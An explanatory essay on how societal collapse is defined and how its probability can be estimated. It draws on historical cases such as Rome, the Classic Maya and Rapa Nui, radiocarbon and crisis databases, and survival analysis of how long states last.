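# How likely is societal collapse from technological change, and how to weigh it against continuity

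## Deciding what counts as a collapse

A society collapses when its population, economy or government shrinks drastically and stays small for a long time. Familiar examples include Mycenaean Greece, the Western Roman Empire and the lowland cities of the Classic Maya. People now also use the word in arguments about climate change, engineered disease, financial crisis and artificial intelligence. These arguments concern how likely modern societies are to collapse, and how much weight to give the possibility that they will adapt and continue, as many earlier societies did.

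Two people who know the evidence equally well can disagree about whether a society collapsed because they define collapse differently. The divine kings who ruled the lowland Maya cities had mostly gone by about 1000 CE, and Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo note in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that scholars on both sides of the dispute accept this. One side calls the episode a collapse and cites the loss of population. The other holds that only a class of warring kings fell, and that Maya society survived in a changed form. Better excavation could narrow the disagreement about how many people died, but it could not settle whether the fall of a ruling class counts as collapse. The definition also affects any estimate of risk, because someone who counts every fallen dynasty will find far more collapses than someone who counts only mass death.

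### Four definitions

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, treats collapse as a political process: "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity covers both hierarchy (how unequal people's access to resources is) and specialisation (how many distinct roles they fill). When a society loses complexity, central control weakens, a single government holds less territory, and trade, specialised work and monument building decline. "Established" means that the society had been at its level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire of early medieval Europe, which he considers a failed attempt at empire building. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and he classes slower losses as weakness or decline. The definition applies to societies of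 any size, so it includes farmers who give up village life and return to foraging as well as Rome.

In *Collapse*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2011) defines collapse more broadly, as a drastic fall in either population or political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time. Diamond's earlier lecture, *Ecological Collapses of Pre-industrial Societies* (2000), required only a "local drastic decrease", with no minimum duration. Diamond concedes that the cut-off is arbitrary and sets it mostly by example. Conquest by a neighbour does not count if the region as a whole keeps its people and complexity, and neither does the replacement of one ruling elite by another. RealKM's *Collapse*, a repost of Diamond's own account of the book, treats the death of every member of a society as too strict a test, and the American downturn of 2008 and the Irish famine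 of 1846–1851 as too mild because they were temporary.

The population of the island of Ireland kept falling for decades after the famine and is still below the roughly eight million counted in the 1841 census. If a drastic and lasting loss of people is enough to count as a collapse, Ireland arguably qualifies, and the only basis for excluding it is an unstated judgement about severity.

Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* that complexity is the wrong thing to measure, because shedding it can save a society. Their best example comes from Tainter, who has argued elsewhere that the Byzantine Empire rejuvenated itself in the seventh century by slashing its government and reorganising its economy around self-sufficient manors. By Tainter's definition, that rescue looks like a collapse. Tainter could reply that Byzantium never dropped a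 full level of complexity, but Steel and colleagues think this misses the difficulty, because simplifying is a poor definition of collapse if it can be a way to avoid one. The end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century raises the same problem, since it broke up large hierarchies and most people would celebrate it.

Under their alternative definition, a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, such as food, water, shelter and security, and cannot easily regain it. A three-day power cut therefore does not count. The capacity may belong to governments, firms, charities or trade networks. Whether it is enough depends on the size of the population. A society of a million people whose farms can now feed only a hundred thousand has collapsed, although those farms could support a smaller society.

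How much this definition differs from Tainter's in practice depends on whether societies that lose complexity usually lose services too. Tainter assumed that they do, and described people in collapsed societies who could no longer rely on defence, public works or food deliveries. Where he is right, the two definitions identify the same events. The link is less clear for the Western Chou, the dynasty whose fall in 771 BCE ended Chinese unity. Centuries of war followed, but by Tainter's own account that period also produced Confucius and many technical and economic advances.

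*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers whether some future invention could make devastation almost certain unless policing or global governance became far stronger. It defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion of today's eight billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom deliberately set this threshold below extinction because he was asking what would be bad enough to justify drastic measures. Someone who dislikes the idea of world government might still accept it to prevent a nuclear holocaust. Forecasting studies often use a similar threshold for a "global catastrophe", the death of 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

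### The choices inside a definition

Any definition of collapse combines four choices: what a society loses, how much of it, over what area and for how long. The disputes above are mostly about what a society loses. The other three choices get less attention but affect the answer just as much.

Only Bostrom defines the size of the loss with figures that anyone could check against statistics. Steel and colleagues' majority test could in principle be applied by counting people, but it excludes a disaster that leaves 45 per cent of a population without food. Definitions that require a "significant" or "drastic" loss leave the historian to judge how much is enough.

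Tainter measures the loss relative to the society, so events in one valley can count as a collapse, whereas Bostrom's threshold applies to the whole world. Steel and colleagues say any system of cooperation can collapse, even one as small as Florida's property insurance market. In their account, a society collapses only when such failures spread from one system to others that depend on it, until most people's basic needs go unmet.

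Definitions of collapse differ on how fast the fall must be and how long its aftermath must last. Tainter requires the fall to happen within "a few decades", while Diamond and Bostrom require the aftermath to be long-lasting. Steel, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse*, reject any requirement that the fall be fast, partly because a society with ample resources could fend off a threat for decades, and partly because the famous cases were slow. In most accounts, the Western Roman Empire took more than two centuries to fall. Even Tainter, who calls Rome the prime example of collapse, dates the steep part of the decline from the division of the empire in 395 to the removal of the last western emperor in 476, and those 81 years stretch the meaning of "a few decades". A speed requirement would also exclude a slow slide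 over a century, which is one of the more plausible ways for a rich modern society to fail.

### Three events, four verdicts

Whether the end of the Soviet Union, the Black Death (the plague that reached Europe in 1347) and the decline of the Classic Maya count as collapses depends on the definition.

| Event | Tainter: rapid loss of complexity | Diamond: drastic, lasting loss of people or complexity | Steel and colleagues: most people's basic needs unmet, hard to reverse | Bostrom: 15% of humanity dead, or world output halved for over a decade |
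|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Yes | Arguable | No, if the successor states worked | No |
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | No | Yes, on population alone | Probably not | Unclear |
| Classic Maya, 800s–900s | Yes, if the speed limit is loose | Yes | Depends on whether people died or left | No |

The Soviet Union was about seventy years old when fifteen governments replaced its one, which fits Tainter's conditions well. Diamond cites it as a society that declined rapidly after its peak. But Steel and colleagues hold that an empire which splits into independent, functioning states has lost complexity without collapsing. Someone could contest that verdict, because the 1990s were harsh in Russia, where output and life expectancy both fell. Even the death of every Soviet citizen would not have met Bostrom's threshold, since the country held roughly 290 million of the world's 5.3 billion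 people, about 5 per cent.

The Black Death is nearly the reverse case. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's 75 to 80 million people, while kingdoms, courts and the Church kept their structure. Whether the plague was a collapse under the basic-needs test is unclear. Steel and colleagues would accept a sharp rise in deaths as evidence that the Maya had collapsed, and the plague caused one. But the deaths came from a disease that no medieval society could stop, and farms and markets went on serving the survivors. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population, then around 400 million, comes to 60 million deaths. Europe's 25 to 40 million deaths fall short of that, so whether the plague meets the threshold depends on losses in the Middle East and Asia, which historians know much less well.

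Whether the Maya case counts as a collapse by the basic-needs standard depends on evidence that may never be found. Starvation, disease and war would point to collapse, while migration towards better opportunities would point to adaptation. Diamond notes that the surviving northern cities show no sign of a mass influx, which counts against large-scale migration, but he also admits, in RealKM's repost, that nobody knows what happened to the millions who lived in the southern lowlands.

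Some events are much easier to classify. In Mycenaean Greece, the number of occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BCE to 40 in the eleventh, writing disappeared, and the population fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to estimates that Tainter reports. This is a collapse by every definition except Bostrom's, which probably no regional disaster in the ancient world would meet.

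No single test handles all these cases, so a broad definition with a stated threshold works best for estimating risk. A collapse is a large, lasting loss of population, economic output or political organisation over a wide area, with the size, area and duration specified each time. A transformation is a deep change of rulers, institutions or way of life in which most of the population and its productive capacity survive. Continuity means that population, output and basic institutions persist through a shock or a long change. The end of the Soviet Union can then count as both a political collapse and, for most of its people, a painful transformation.

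### Collapse, the end of a state, extinction and disempowerment

People most easily confuse collapse with state termination, the end of a particular state or dynasty. A government is one system among several, and others may keep feeding and protecting people after it fails. Steel and colleagues consider a small island state that rising seas make uninhabitable. If other countries turn its people away and most of them go without food or shelter, the society has collapsed. If neighbours take them in and meet their needs but the government dissolves, the state has ended but the society has not collapsed. The government might even survive abroad, with income from fishing licences in its old waters. Tuvalu, a Pacific atoll nation of about 11,000 people, amended its constitution in 2023 to declare that it would continue to exist even if it lost its territory.

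Extinction lies at the other extreme. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as the disappearance of every living human. They argue that it needs its own explanation because people live in many places under different conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Between ordinary collapse and extinction they place irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. A restored civilisation need not have today's institutions. Past collapses were regional and often reversible. Egypt's Old Kingdom fell in 2181 BCE, and order began to return fifty years later.

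Their remaining category, permanent human disempowerment, is when people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. It could begin without a disaster, and population, output and even complexity could all rise while it happened, so most measures of collapse would miss it. Gradual disempowerment is the slow version, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work these depend on. An argument that one of these outcomes is likely is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the others are.

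### From past cases to a probability

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable. Diamond's 2000 lecture, for example, gives the fates of seventeen Pacific islands or island groups. On five, including Tonga and Tikopia, the population flourished until Europeans arrived. Seven, including Easter Island, suffered environmental damage and a fall in population. On the other five, nobody was left alive.

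If any such decline counts as a collapse, the base rate is 12 out of 17, or 71 per cent. If only complete disappearance counts, it is 5 out of 17, or 29 per cent. The reference class is also questionable. Elsewhere in the lecture Diamond puts the number of vanished Polynesian societies at a dozen, which would raise the 29 per cent to about half (12 of 24), and archaeologists dispute the account of Easter Island. Small, isolated islands are poor models for a modern trading state. Any base rate for collapse depends on choices like these, even if they are unstated.

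The islands' 29 per cent also lacks a time span. A hazard rate supplies one: it is the chance that something ends in a given year, provided it has lasted until then. Suppose the hazard rate is h and stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times, (1 − h)^n. The chance of an ending at some point in those n years is what remains:

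1 − (1 − h)^n

If the risk of ending is 1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100 = 0.366, so the chance of ending within the century is about 63 per cent. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100 per cent, which is too high because each year's risk applies only to whatever has survived the years before.

The formula also converts a chance over many years into a yearly rate. If P is the chance over n years, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). If each island had been exposed for a thousand years, a 29 per cent chance of disappearance would be about 0.035 per cent a year, or 3.4 per cent a century. That assumption is crude because Polynesians settled the islands at very different dates.

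A constant yearly risk is an assumption, and much of the argument between collapse and continuity is about how the risk changes over time. People who fear new technology usually think it is rising, and people who trust in adaptation think it is flat or falling. The yearly chances of survival still multiply when the risk changes. If the risk is 1 per cent a year for fifty years and 2 per cent a year for the next fifty, the chance of lasting the century is 0.605 × 0.364 = 0.22. The chance of an ending is then 78 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the risk stays at 1 per cent.

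For a given average rate, by contrast, uncertainty about the rate lowers the estimated risk over a century. Suppose the true hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent a year, an average of 1 per cent. The chance of collapse over a century is then either 9.5 or 85.3 per cent, which averages 47 per cent. A known hazard of 1 per cent a year would give 63 per cent. The uncertain case gives a lower figure because, if the hazard is high, most of the risk falls in the early decades and the later ones add little.

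## Reading the record of past collapses

Most of the famous cases behind any base rate of collapse are contested. These societies are usually famous because they are supposed to have collapsed, so researchers often start from the collapse and look for its cause. It is fairer to first fix the region, the dates and the threshold for collapse, and then ask separately what happened to the population, the economy and the government. Collapse and transformation usually imply different outcomes for at least one of these. If most people in a region died, settlements should thin out everywhere, whereas if they moved, other places should have grown. It also helps to find a neighbour that survived the same trouble, because a cause present in both places cannot by itself explain why only one fell.

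### Rome, west and east

The last western emperor lost his throne in 476, while the eastern half of the empire, ruled from Constantinople, lasted until 1453. Most of the evidence for collapse in the west comes from ordinary objects. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), points out that even modest western households once used well-made pottery from large workshops and lived under tiled roofs, and that both later became rare. The decline was worst in Britain, where Roman government ended around 410. Within a few decades, people there had stopped using coins for everyday purchases and the large potteries had closed. The city of Rome shrank from several hundred thousand people to well under a hundred thousand by the middle of the sixth century.

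The case for transformation draws more on laws, letters and religion, and Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) did much to establish it. The new Germanic kings kept Latin, employed Roman officials and issued codes of Roman law, and bishops took on much of the running of cities. Around 500, Italy still had a Senate, consuls and a working tax system under its Gothic king, Theoderic.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different things in different places. Britain lost both output and political organisation and did not regain them for centuries, which is a collapse. Italy in 500 looks like a transformation, but the eastern emperor Justinian fought from 535 to 554 to reconquer it, and the war ruined much of the country. A historian whose account ends in 500 will therefore classify Italy differently from one whose account ends in 560.

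The eastern half of the Roman Empire had the same religion, the same law and much the same bureaucracy as the western half, so none of these alone can explain the western fall. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Navigating polycrisis* that the eastern half also survived decades of poor climate, famine and plague. It did lose Egypt and Syria to Arab armies in the seventh century. The number of collapses depends on whether the empire is counted as one state, which lost half its territory and lasted another thousand years, or as two, one of which collapsed.

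### The Classic Maya

The collapse reading of the Maya case is based on the southern lowlands, where the royal cities emptied between roughly 800 and 1000. The last known monument dated in the traditional Long Count calendar is from 909, and much of the region stayed thinly populated for centuries. The transformation reading is based on the Maya as a whole. Chichen Itza, in the north, flourished while southern cities were failing. The Maya went on writing books and building towns, and their last independent kingdom held out against Spain until 1697.

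Hoyer and colleagues' 2023 paper gives reasons to doubt that drought, the most popular explanation for the southern losses, was enough to cause them. Several other Mesoamerican cities thrived in the same dry conditions. Japan's Ashikaga shogunate, comparable in territory and population to the Classic Maya states, also faced serious drought and overcame it.

Diamond points out that the northern cities show no mass influx, but this does not settle whether the southerners died or left, because the decline was slow. If the south lost nine people in ten over 150 years, its population fell by about 1.5 per cent a year (1 − 0.1^(1/150)). Extra deaths, fewer births and steady departures could together produce that decline without any single year that looked like a catastrophe, and gradual migration would be much harder to detect in the north than a sudden influx. "Collapse" still fairly clearly describes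 what happened to the southern lowlands, which lost most of their people and all of their royal governments for a very long time, but "transformation" better describes what happened to the Maya as a people.

### Rapa Nui

New evidence has greatly changed the assessment of what happened on Rapa Nui, or Easter Island. Polynesian settlers had reached the island by about 1250. In the collapse account, which Diamond did much to popularise, their numbers grew to about 15,000, they felled the trees, and in the 1600s they suffered famine and war. European visitors in the 1700s put the population at 1,500 to 3,000, which would mean that only 10 to 20 per cent had survived. In the rival account, the island never had close to 15,000 people, and the visitors met a small population that had grown slowly since settlement.

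The visitors' estimates fit both stories because they date from after the supposed crash. But a sharp fall in population leaves traces in the DNA of later generations. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders to look for these traces. The islanders were probably born before the disasters of the 1860s, and collectors took their remains to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. From patterns in which genetic variants are inherited together, the researchers estimated the island's effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same genetic variation) over the previous hundred generations. It was lowest about 28 generations before these people were born, around the time of settlement, and then rose steadily.

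More than one history can produce the same curve, so the team also simulated populations that shrank at settlement and then faced a possible second crash in the 1600s, which 10, 50 or 100 per cent of people survived. The real genomes best matched the runs with no second crash and did not fit those in which half or fewer survived. The evidence against a smaller loss, such as a fifth, is much weaker. The method also estimates relative population sizes rather than head counts, and the team stresses that it cannot measure ecological damage, which certainly happened.

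An earlier radiocarbon study, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, reached a compatible result in a different way. None of its four fitted models of the island's population showed a collapse before European contact, although the dates were not enough to determine which model was right.

Rapa Nui's population did collapse in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox followed. Only about 110 people remained, 93 to 96 per cent fewer than the 1,500 to 3,000 that visitors had reported. The island therefore still belongs in a list of collapses, but as a case of slavery and imported disease. Removing it from the islands that declined after damaging their environment lowers the rate among Diamond's Pacific islands from 12 in 17 (71 per cent) to 11 in 17 (65 per cent).

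### The dispute over *Questioning Collapse*

In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, specialists respond to Diamond on cases including the Maya and Rapa Nui. A 2010 review of the same title on the anthropology blog Savage Minds summarizes their objections. Millions of Maya are alive today, so the contributors find it odd to say that Maya society disappeared. They doubt that whole societies "choose" anything, since different groups within them want different things. They also find Diamond's idea of success inconsistent, because the Norse colony in Greenland, which he counts as a failure, lasted longer than any of the modern societies he counts as successes. On Rapa Nui, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo wrote that the right word was "not ecocide but genocide".

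Diamond reviewed *Questioning Collapse* in *Nature* in February 2010 without mentioning that the book attacked his own work. He saw no sense in calling a society "heart-warmingly resilient" when most of its people had vanished, or when it had lost writing, state government and great art for centuries. He argued that the first decline was big enough to be called a collapse even where survivors later rebuilt. The contributors answered in an open letter, *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse* (McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues, 2010). They wrote that many people had survived under changed conditions, and that Diamond kept confusing deep social change with extinction. They also disputed his facts, including his claim that the Greenland Norse had starved. One contributor telephoned Niels Lynnerup, whose study of the Norse settlers was the obvious source for that claim, and Lynnerup had no idea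 what evidence Diamond meant.

Diamond has the stronger argument about descendants, because a society can have millions of living descendants and still have suffered an enormous loss of population. A population that loses nine people in ten and then grows by 0.25 per cent a year regains its old size in about 920 years, which is less time than has passed since the southern Maya cities emptied. His critics are more convincing on some of the cases, above all Rapa Nui, where DNA evidence has since supported Hunt and Lipo's claim that deforestation did not cause a population collapse.

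Degroot and colleagues argued in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (*Nature*, 2021) that research on climate and past societies suffers from several biases, including a tendency to focus on disasters. Their own case studies identified five ways in which populations survived climatic pressure and often did well under it, such as migration and political reform. A bias towards disasters can badly distort the base rate of collapse. If there were 50 collapses and 400 survivals, and scholars wrote up 40 of each, collapses would make up half the cases in the literature but only 11 per cent of all cases.

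### Population downturns over 30,000 years

One remedy is to count every downturn that a consistent method can find. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, did this with radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal, bone and seeds behind, so the number of dated samples from a period roughly indicates how many people lived there. Each radiocarbon measurement gives a spread of possible calendar years, and adding up the spreads for a whole region gives a curve of activity over time. The team pooled near-identical dates from the same site so a heavily excavated site would not dominate. They then fitted an exponential growth curve to each region, simulated it a thousand times, and recorded a downturn wherever the real curve fell below the 90 per cent range of the simulations.

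This produced 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. The team scored each one using the curve's level at the start (b), at the lowest point (x) and at the end (e). They use "resilience" to mean only recovery, and call the ability to withstand a shock "resistance".

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If activity starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90, resistance is 1 − 80/140 = 0.43 and resilience is 80/50 − 1 = 0.6. A resistance of 1 means no fall, and a resilience of 1 means full recovery. A fall of a third gives a resistance of 0.5, so the scores should not be read as percentages.

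The median downturn lasted 98 years, or about four generations. Activity fell by more than half in 53 cases (34 per cent). Most downturns (86 per cent) ended with activity still below its starting level, though in about 40 per cent of cases it had regained at least nine-tenths of that level. Past populations therefore usually recovered most of the way, but slowly. The sample cannot show how often downturns occur, because it excludes studies that found none.

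The paper's main finding is that downturns were shallower, and recovery better, where downturns were more frequent. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of the variation in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people with other ways of life. The paper's speculative explanation is that survivors learned from each downturn and passed the knowledge on.

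There are reasons to be careful with this finding. The team calculated frequency by dividing a downturn's place in the region's sequence by that downturn's own length. A region's third downturn scores 3/50 × 1,000 = 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 300. Short downturns therefore count as frequent, and they also have less time to become deep, so some of the link may come from this calculation. Survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that lasted long enough to be seen, could also contribute, because a region that people abandon after its first disaster has no later downturns to count. The resilience formula also ranks some strong recoveries below no recovery. A population that falls from 100 to 90 and then climbs to 130 scores −0.5, lower than one that never recovers. The team knew that negative scores marked populations that had overtaken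 their starting level, but those scores are still the lowest values in a statistical model.

### 168 crises

Population curves leave out politics, which the Crisis Database (CrisisDB) is meant to cover. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age, recording which consequences each one brought, such as warfare, epidemics or constitutional reform. These consequences were uncorrelated, so knowing that a crisis led to one kind of disaster does little to help predict whether it led to another. The paper concludes that there is no "typical" crisis. A 2024 preprint of the same study reported that a society's territory, religion, administrative size and place in time also did little to predict the outcome.

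*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), Florian Jehn's summary of the preprint, gives the most important figures for a base rate. About half of the crises involved some kind of civil war, and only about 5 per cent, or roughly eight cases, ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years. Crises were about as severe in 1850 as in 1000 BCE.

Yet some of the same researchers describe their sample much more darkly in a policy brief, *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), writing that the "vast majority" of cases ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or complete collapse. The two descriptions are compatible because the outcomes are joined by "or", so a crisis that led to civil war but not collapse counts towards the vast majority. A reader who remembers only "collapse" will overestimate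 its frequency many times over.

The severity scores need similar care. The brief adds up 15 possible outcomes for each crisis, and in the published data for *Navigating polycrisis*, which used 13, each outcome is marked as present or absent. The deposition of a ruler therefore adds as much to the score as the collapse of a population. The sample also has gaps that bias it in opposite directions. Jehn reports that the team began with 250 cases and dropped those with too little information, and societies that fell apart completely may well have left the fewest records. Crises that died down, however, often never entered the record as crises. Because the database starts from crises, 5 per cent is the chance of collapse once a crisis has begun. It can't be turned into a yearly risk without knowing how often crises begin, which can't be learned from these data.

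For policy, the most interesting cases are the ones that went well. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four: the early Roman Republic, England in the Chartist period of the 1820s and 1830s, Russia under Tsar Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century. In Rome, ordinary citizens left the city in 494 BCE to protest debt, rent and conscription. Over the next two centuries, the ruling families granted them official representatives, land, debt relief and finally the power to make laws. *Crises Averted* credits these reforms, but also constant wars, which gave the rulers a reason to keep their soldiers content, and conquest, which supplied new land to hand out. Few governments could or should copy those last two conditions.

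The researchers picked these four because they ended mildly, so the comparison cannot show how often societies made similar reforms and fell into civil war anyway. According to Jehn, the severity of a crisis and the extent of reform do not correlate across the whole sample. Reform could still work if severe crises also force governments to reform and the two effects cancel out, but the finding gives little support to the brief's confident advice. A crisis counted as averted may also only have been postponed. Rome's quarrels over land and debt returned in 133 BCE and led to a century of intermittent civil war, and the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, 56 years after Alexander freed the serfs.

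### What the record leaves out

Officials, priests and landowners wrote most of the surviving texts, and they had the most to lose when a state fell. Some of their tenants may have been better off without the taxes and levies, but they rarely left an account. Averages over a whole society, by contrast, hide local disasters. A kingdom can keep its borders, its court and most of its people while one province starves, and a database will then record continuity.

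Long time spans also hide suffering. Suppose a famine kills 200,000 of a region's million people in three years, and the population then grows by 0.5 per cent a year, returning to its old size in about 45 years. Radiocarbon dates commonly carry uncertainties of several decades, so a population curve based on them could easily miss the dip.

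## Estimating risk from how long states have lasted

The Crisis Database is built from cases of crisis, so it cannot show how often ordinary states end. Lists of states with start and end dates can, because they include the years each state survived. Several researchers have studied such lists using survival analysis, the method actuaries use for deaths and engineers use for machine failures. It gives a yearly risk of state termination, which is much broader than collapse and can include a coup that replaces one dynasty with another.

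### From a list of dates to a hazard rate

The first step in survival analysis is to convert dates into ages. The table gives these ages for seven Chinese dynasties and for the People's Republic of China, which still exists.

| State | Age in years | States that had reached this age | Share surviving past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 15 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Sui | 37 | 7 | 0.75 |
| People's Republic | 77, still standing | 6 | 0.75 |
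| Yuan | 97 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Qing | 268 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Ming | 276 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Tang | 289 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Song | 319 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the survival curve. At each ending, the share still standing is multiplied by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of states that had reached that age and d is the number that ended. The Yuan fell at age 97, which five states reached, so the share drops from 0.75 to 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimator, and *Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) applies it to simulated political regimes. The People's Republic is included in n up to age 77 but never counted as an ending, because nobody knows how long it will last. Omitting states that still exist makes lifespans look too short.

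The fraction d/n is the hazard at that age. Three of these dynasties ended within a century, none ended between the ages of 97 and 268, and the other four ended within the next 51 years. With only seven dynasties, this pattern could easily be chance.

Hazards can stay flat, rise or fall with age. The next table follows 100 imaginary states through three centuries.

| Chance of ending in the first, second and third century | Left after 100 years | After 200 | After 300 |
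|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 30%, 30%, 30% | 70 | 49 | 34 |
| Rising, then level: 15%, 40%, 40% | 85 | 51 | 31 |
| Falling: 50%, 25%, 10% | 50 | 38 | 34 |

If the hazard is flat, a state that has lasted 300 years is as likely to end next year as a new one, and lifespans follow an exponential distribution, as in radioactive decay. If the hazard rises, states become more likely to end as they get older, and if it falls, they become less likely to. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, gives house sparrows as an example of the flat pattern, humans of the rising one, and clams, which mostly die as eggs or larvae, of the falling one. In all three rows of the table, about a third of states survive 300 years, so an average lifespan isn't enough to identify the pattern. The patterns differ mainly in the early years, where the historical record is weakest.

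### Whether states age

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed two lists of premodern states, 324 from MOROS (Mortality of States) and 291 from Seshat, a historical databank. In both, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states can last for millennia. The human risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

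A state's yearly risk of ending has stopped rising by its 200th year, so the headline of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) wrongly suggests that states are due to end at that age. Luke Kemp, one of the study's co-authors, adds that the states in the Crisis Database lasted about 201 years on average. He reports this in a BBC article that appears in Bangladesh Post as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). But a constant yearly risk could produce the same average as a rising one, so the figure isn't evidence that states become more fragile with age.

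Samuel Arbesman had reached the opposite conclusion in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), which covered 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, meaning that an empire's risk of ending in a given year was the same at age 20 as at age 200. Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) repeated the test on 168 empires and found the same pattern. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is about 0.69 times the mean. The 168 empires had a mean lifespan of 298 years, a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210, against a predicted 207. A formal test of the fit gave a p-value of 0.71, which is no reason to reject a constant risk. The usual version of that test is too lenient when the mean is estimated from the same data, but with a p-value that high, the result would probably hold after correction.

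Harper also found a constant hazard of 0.35 per cent a year among 87 agrarian civilisations from an earlier list of Kemp's. That result is less secure than it looks, because Harper's fitted curve starts at 107 civilisations and takes 58 years to fall to 87. This may be because few civilisations ended in their early decades, as Scheffer and colleagues would predict, or because a single outlier at the far end skewed the fit.

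Anders Sandberg addresses this question in *The Lifespan of Civilizations: Do Societies "Age," or Is Collapse Just Bad Luck?*, a chapter in a 2023 volume that Centeno co-edited. By Harper's account, Sandberg concludes that civilisations do not age as such. But they do change their surroundings as they grow, and the new surroundings may be more dangerous. Risk could then rise over a state's life even though nothing inside it had worn out, and researchers could not tell this apart from ageing using only a list of dates.

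Sample size explains part of the disagreement. About 13 of Arbesman's 42 empires should have ended in their first century under the flat pattern in the table above, and about 6 under the rising pattern. Chance would typically move either count up or down by 3, so 42 empires were barely enough to distinguish the two patterns. Ciliberti's 168 empires should have been enough, because the expected counts are 50 and 25 and chance would typically move them by only about 6.

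Differences in which states each list includes probably explain more. Ciliberti includes regimes that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich and the First Mexican Empire. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) is stricter, and counts a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. That rule will tend to exclude states that ended with their founders, and short-lived states also leave fewer records.

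Either omission would make young states look safer than they were. Suppose the true hazard is flat at 0.35 per cent a year, so that about 161 of every 1,000 states end within 50 years. If half of those are missing from the record, historians would see 80 early endings among 919 states, or 8.7 per cent, and then see 16.1 per cent of the survivors end in the next 50 years. The risk would seem to nearly double with age, though it had not changed. But the record could mimic a rise lasting two centuries only if it also missed many states that survived for 100 or 150 years, which is harder to believe.

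Scheffer and colleagues' result also held when they excluded dynasties and used upper and lower estimates for disputed dates. The agreement between their two lists is weaker support, since Kemp used Seshat as one of the sources for MOROS. Some rise in risk with age seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence doesn't establish a law.

Every list of how long states lasted depends on disputed dates. Counted from the division of the Roman Empire in 395, the Byzantine Empire lasted 1,058 years if it ended with the fall of Constantinople in 1453, 809 if it ended when crusaders sacked the city in 1204, and about 250 if it ended when it lost territory to the Arab conquests. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates or statehood were too doubtful, including the Maya and Rapa Nui, two of the most debated cases of collapse. Elam and Venice are missing for the same reason,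 though both are among the five longest-lived entries on Ciliberti's list.

A state's territory is not a much better warning of collapse than its age. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits one curve of rise, peak and decline to the territory of very different empires. Ciliberti, who measured size by counting the modern countries inside each empire, found that those lasting less than three centuries stayed near their largest size until they fell. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably first. Ciliberti also scaled each empire's life from 0 at its start to 1 at its end. A state that still exists cannot be placed on that scale because its end date is unknown.

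### Converting a lifespan into a yearly risk

If half of all states last 200 years and the yearly hazard h is flat, then

(1 − h)^200 = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/200) = 0.0035

That is 0.35 per cent a year. The chance of ending within a century is 1 − 0.5^(100/200) = 0.29, or 29 per cent.

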